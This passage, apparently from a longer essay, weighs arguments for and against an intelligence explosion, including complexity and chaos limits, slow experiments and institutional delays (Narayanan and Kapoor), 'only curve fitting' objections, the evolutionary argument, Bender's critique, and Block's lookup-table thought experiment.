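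In addition to his halving series, Walsh suggests that returns could diminish because problems get harder faster than machines improve. Computational complexity provides clear examples. If a computer can just manage to check every order in which a van could visit 20 addresses, a computer a million times as fast could manage only 24. Some other problems have no algorithm that always gives the right answer, however fast the computer. But as Walsh notes, good approximate methods often avoid the worst cases, and a delivery company rarely needs the perfect route. His argument limits what a superhuman machine could solve exactly, but it doesn't show that such a machine couldn't make progress on AI research.

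Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world, and argues that if someone sped up the whole simulation, neither the programs nor the people outside would observe intelligence exploding. The programs and their surroundings would speed up together, so life inside would seem unchanged. The programs could tell only by looking out at the real world, which would appear to slow down. People outside would see activity that was soon too fast to follow. They might eventually see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone without the key.

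Chalmers thinks both groups would probably notice something. The speed-up is unlikely to be uniform, and better algorithms would change how the programs think as well as how fast. An AI working on its successor also would not be sealed off like Hutter's world, because it would have to wait for chips, experiments and people. It would notice the delays, and people would notice what it produced. Hutter's example still shows that faster computing and greater intelligence are different, and that an observer could mistake one for the other.

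### What intelligence can't hurry

Even a mind far above human level would face problems that more thought doesn't solve. One is chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times as accurately would extend the useful forecast by about 20 days, and measuring it a million times as accurately would extend it by about 40. A machine could sometimes avoid the problem by controlling a system instead of predicting it, or by choosing plans that work in any weather.

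Slow experiments are a more common limit. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test, a machine that designs it instantly cuts the total from ten years to eight, and only shorter testing could reduce it further.

Institutions also delay the adoption of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, courts and power companies have to test a system, train staff and decide who is responsible when it fails.

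By November 2026 the two had developed this into a position that assumes rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect society to be transformed only as fast as people and organisations change. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

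Kapoor and his colleagues give the example of medicine, where one side predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases and the other replies that clinical trials take years. They accept the reply but think it should start a discussion of whether computer simulation or different regulation could make trials faster without making them less safe.

Their position is a good answer to people who infer rapid social change directly from rapid technical progress. It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can test new training methods on their own computers without outside approval. Kapoor and his colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research. Institutions also delay uses that need approval more than uses that don't. Harm could therefore arrive sooner than the benefits, since a criminal can use a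 new hacking tool immediately while a hospital waits for a trial before it adopts a new treatment.

### "Only" curve fitting

People who call machine learning "only curve fitting" usually mean that the simplicity of the training method limits what the trained system can do. Evolution is a counterexample. Organisms vary slightly, and those that leave more offspring pass on more of their traits. This process has no foresight and never selected for proving theorems, but it produced brains that can prove them. Arguing that a model can only predict tokens because training only rewards predicting the next one makes the same mistake as arguing that people can only reproduce because natural selection only favours reproduction. Even if predicting tokens is all a model does, predicting them well may require working something out.

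The evolution of human intelligence proves less than enthusiasts sometimes claim. Anyone who wonders about the origin of intelligence must live where evolution produced it, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised this problem in reply to Chalmers, who afterwards gave his evolutionary argument a secondary role. Evolution shows that a simple procedure can produce a sophisticated mind, but not that gradient descent will do so with the data and computers that people have.

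Specific facts about how a system is trained can limit what it can do. Passively collected data can't settle most causal questions without further assumptions. A network trained to score answers as people would becomes unreliable when the answers differ too much from the ones people judged. Both limits depend on what information the training supplies, and developers can change that while still using gradient descent. A sceptic who dismisses a system as "only" the product of its training therefore has to name the missing information or ability and show that no available kind of training provides it.

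The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, challenges a more basic assumption, that learning and intelligence are computable, which she calls unfounded. The 1955 research proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence" conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender also objects that the term lumps together unrelated technologies, from chess programs to systems that predict the shapes of proteins. This second objection is a useful warning against treating progress in one of them as progress in all. The first matters less to an intelligence explosion, which needs particular abilities, such as programming and mathematics, that machines have already shown they can have.

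The opposite inference, from good performance to understanding, fails too. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person by looking up each answer. No one could build such a table, but smaller examples of good performance without understanding are easy to find. The network that learned addition modulo 113 gave the same answers to its training questions before and after it found a general method. Researchers could tell the difference only by testing it on new questions or looking inside it. The model that predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly failed to apply Newton's law when researchers asked it about forces.

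*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against reading too much into an AI system's failures or its test scores. A capable system may fail at something obvious, so such a failure alone doesn't show that it lacks general ability. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show broad ability either, because the test was designed for people, and in people the skills it measures tend to go with other skills.

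Chalmers avoids the question of whether machines really understand by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. If a system produces superintelligent results, it will transform the world whether or not it is conscious or has a mind. This measure is enough for his argument, but the system must do well on whatever problems come up, not only on those in a test. A company that lets a model choose its research projects because the model scores well on programming tests is assuming that skill at one goes with skill at the other, which the tests didn't measure.
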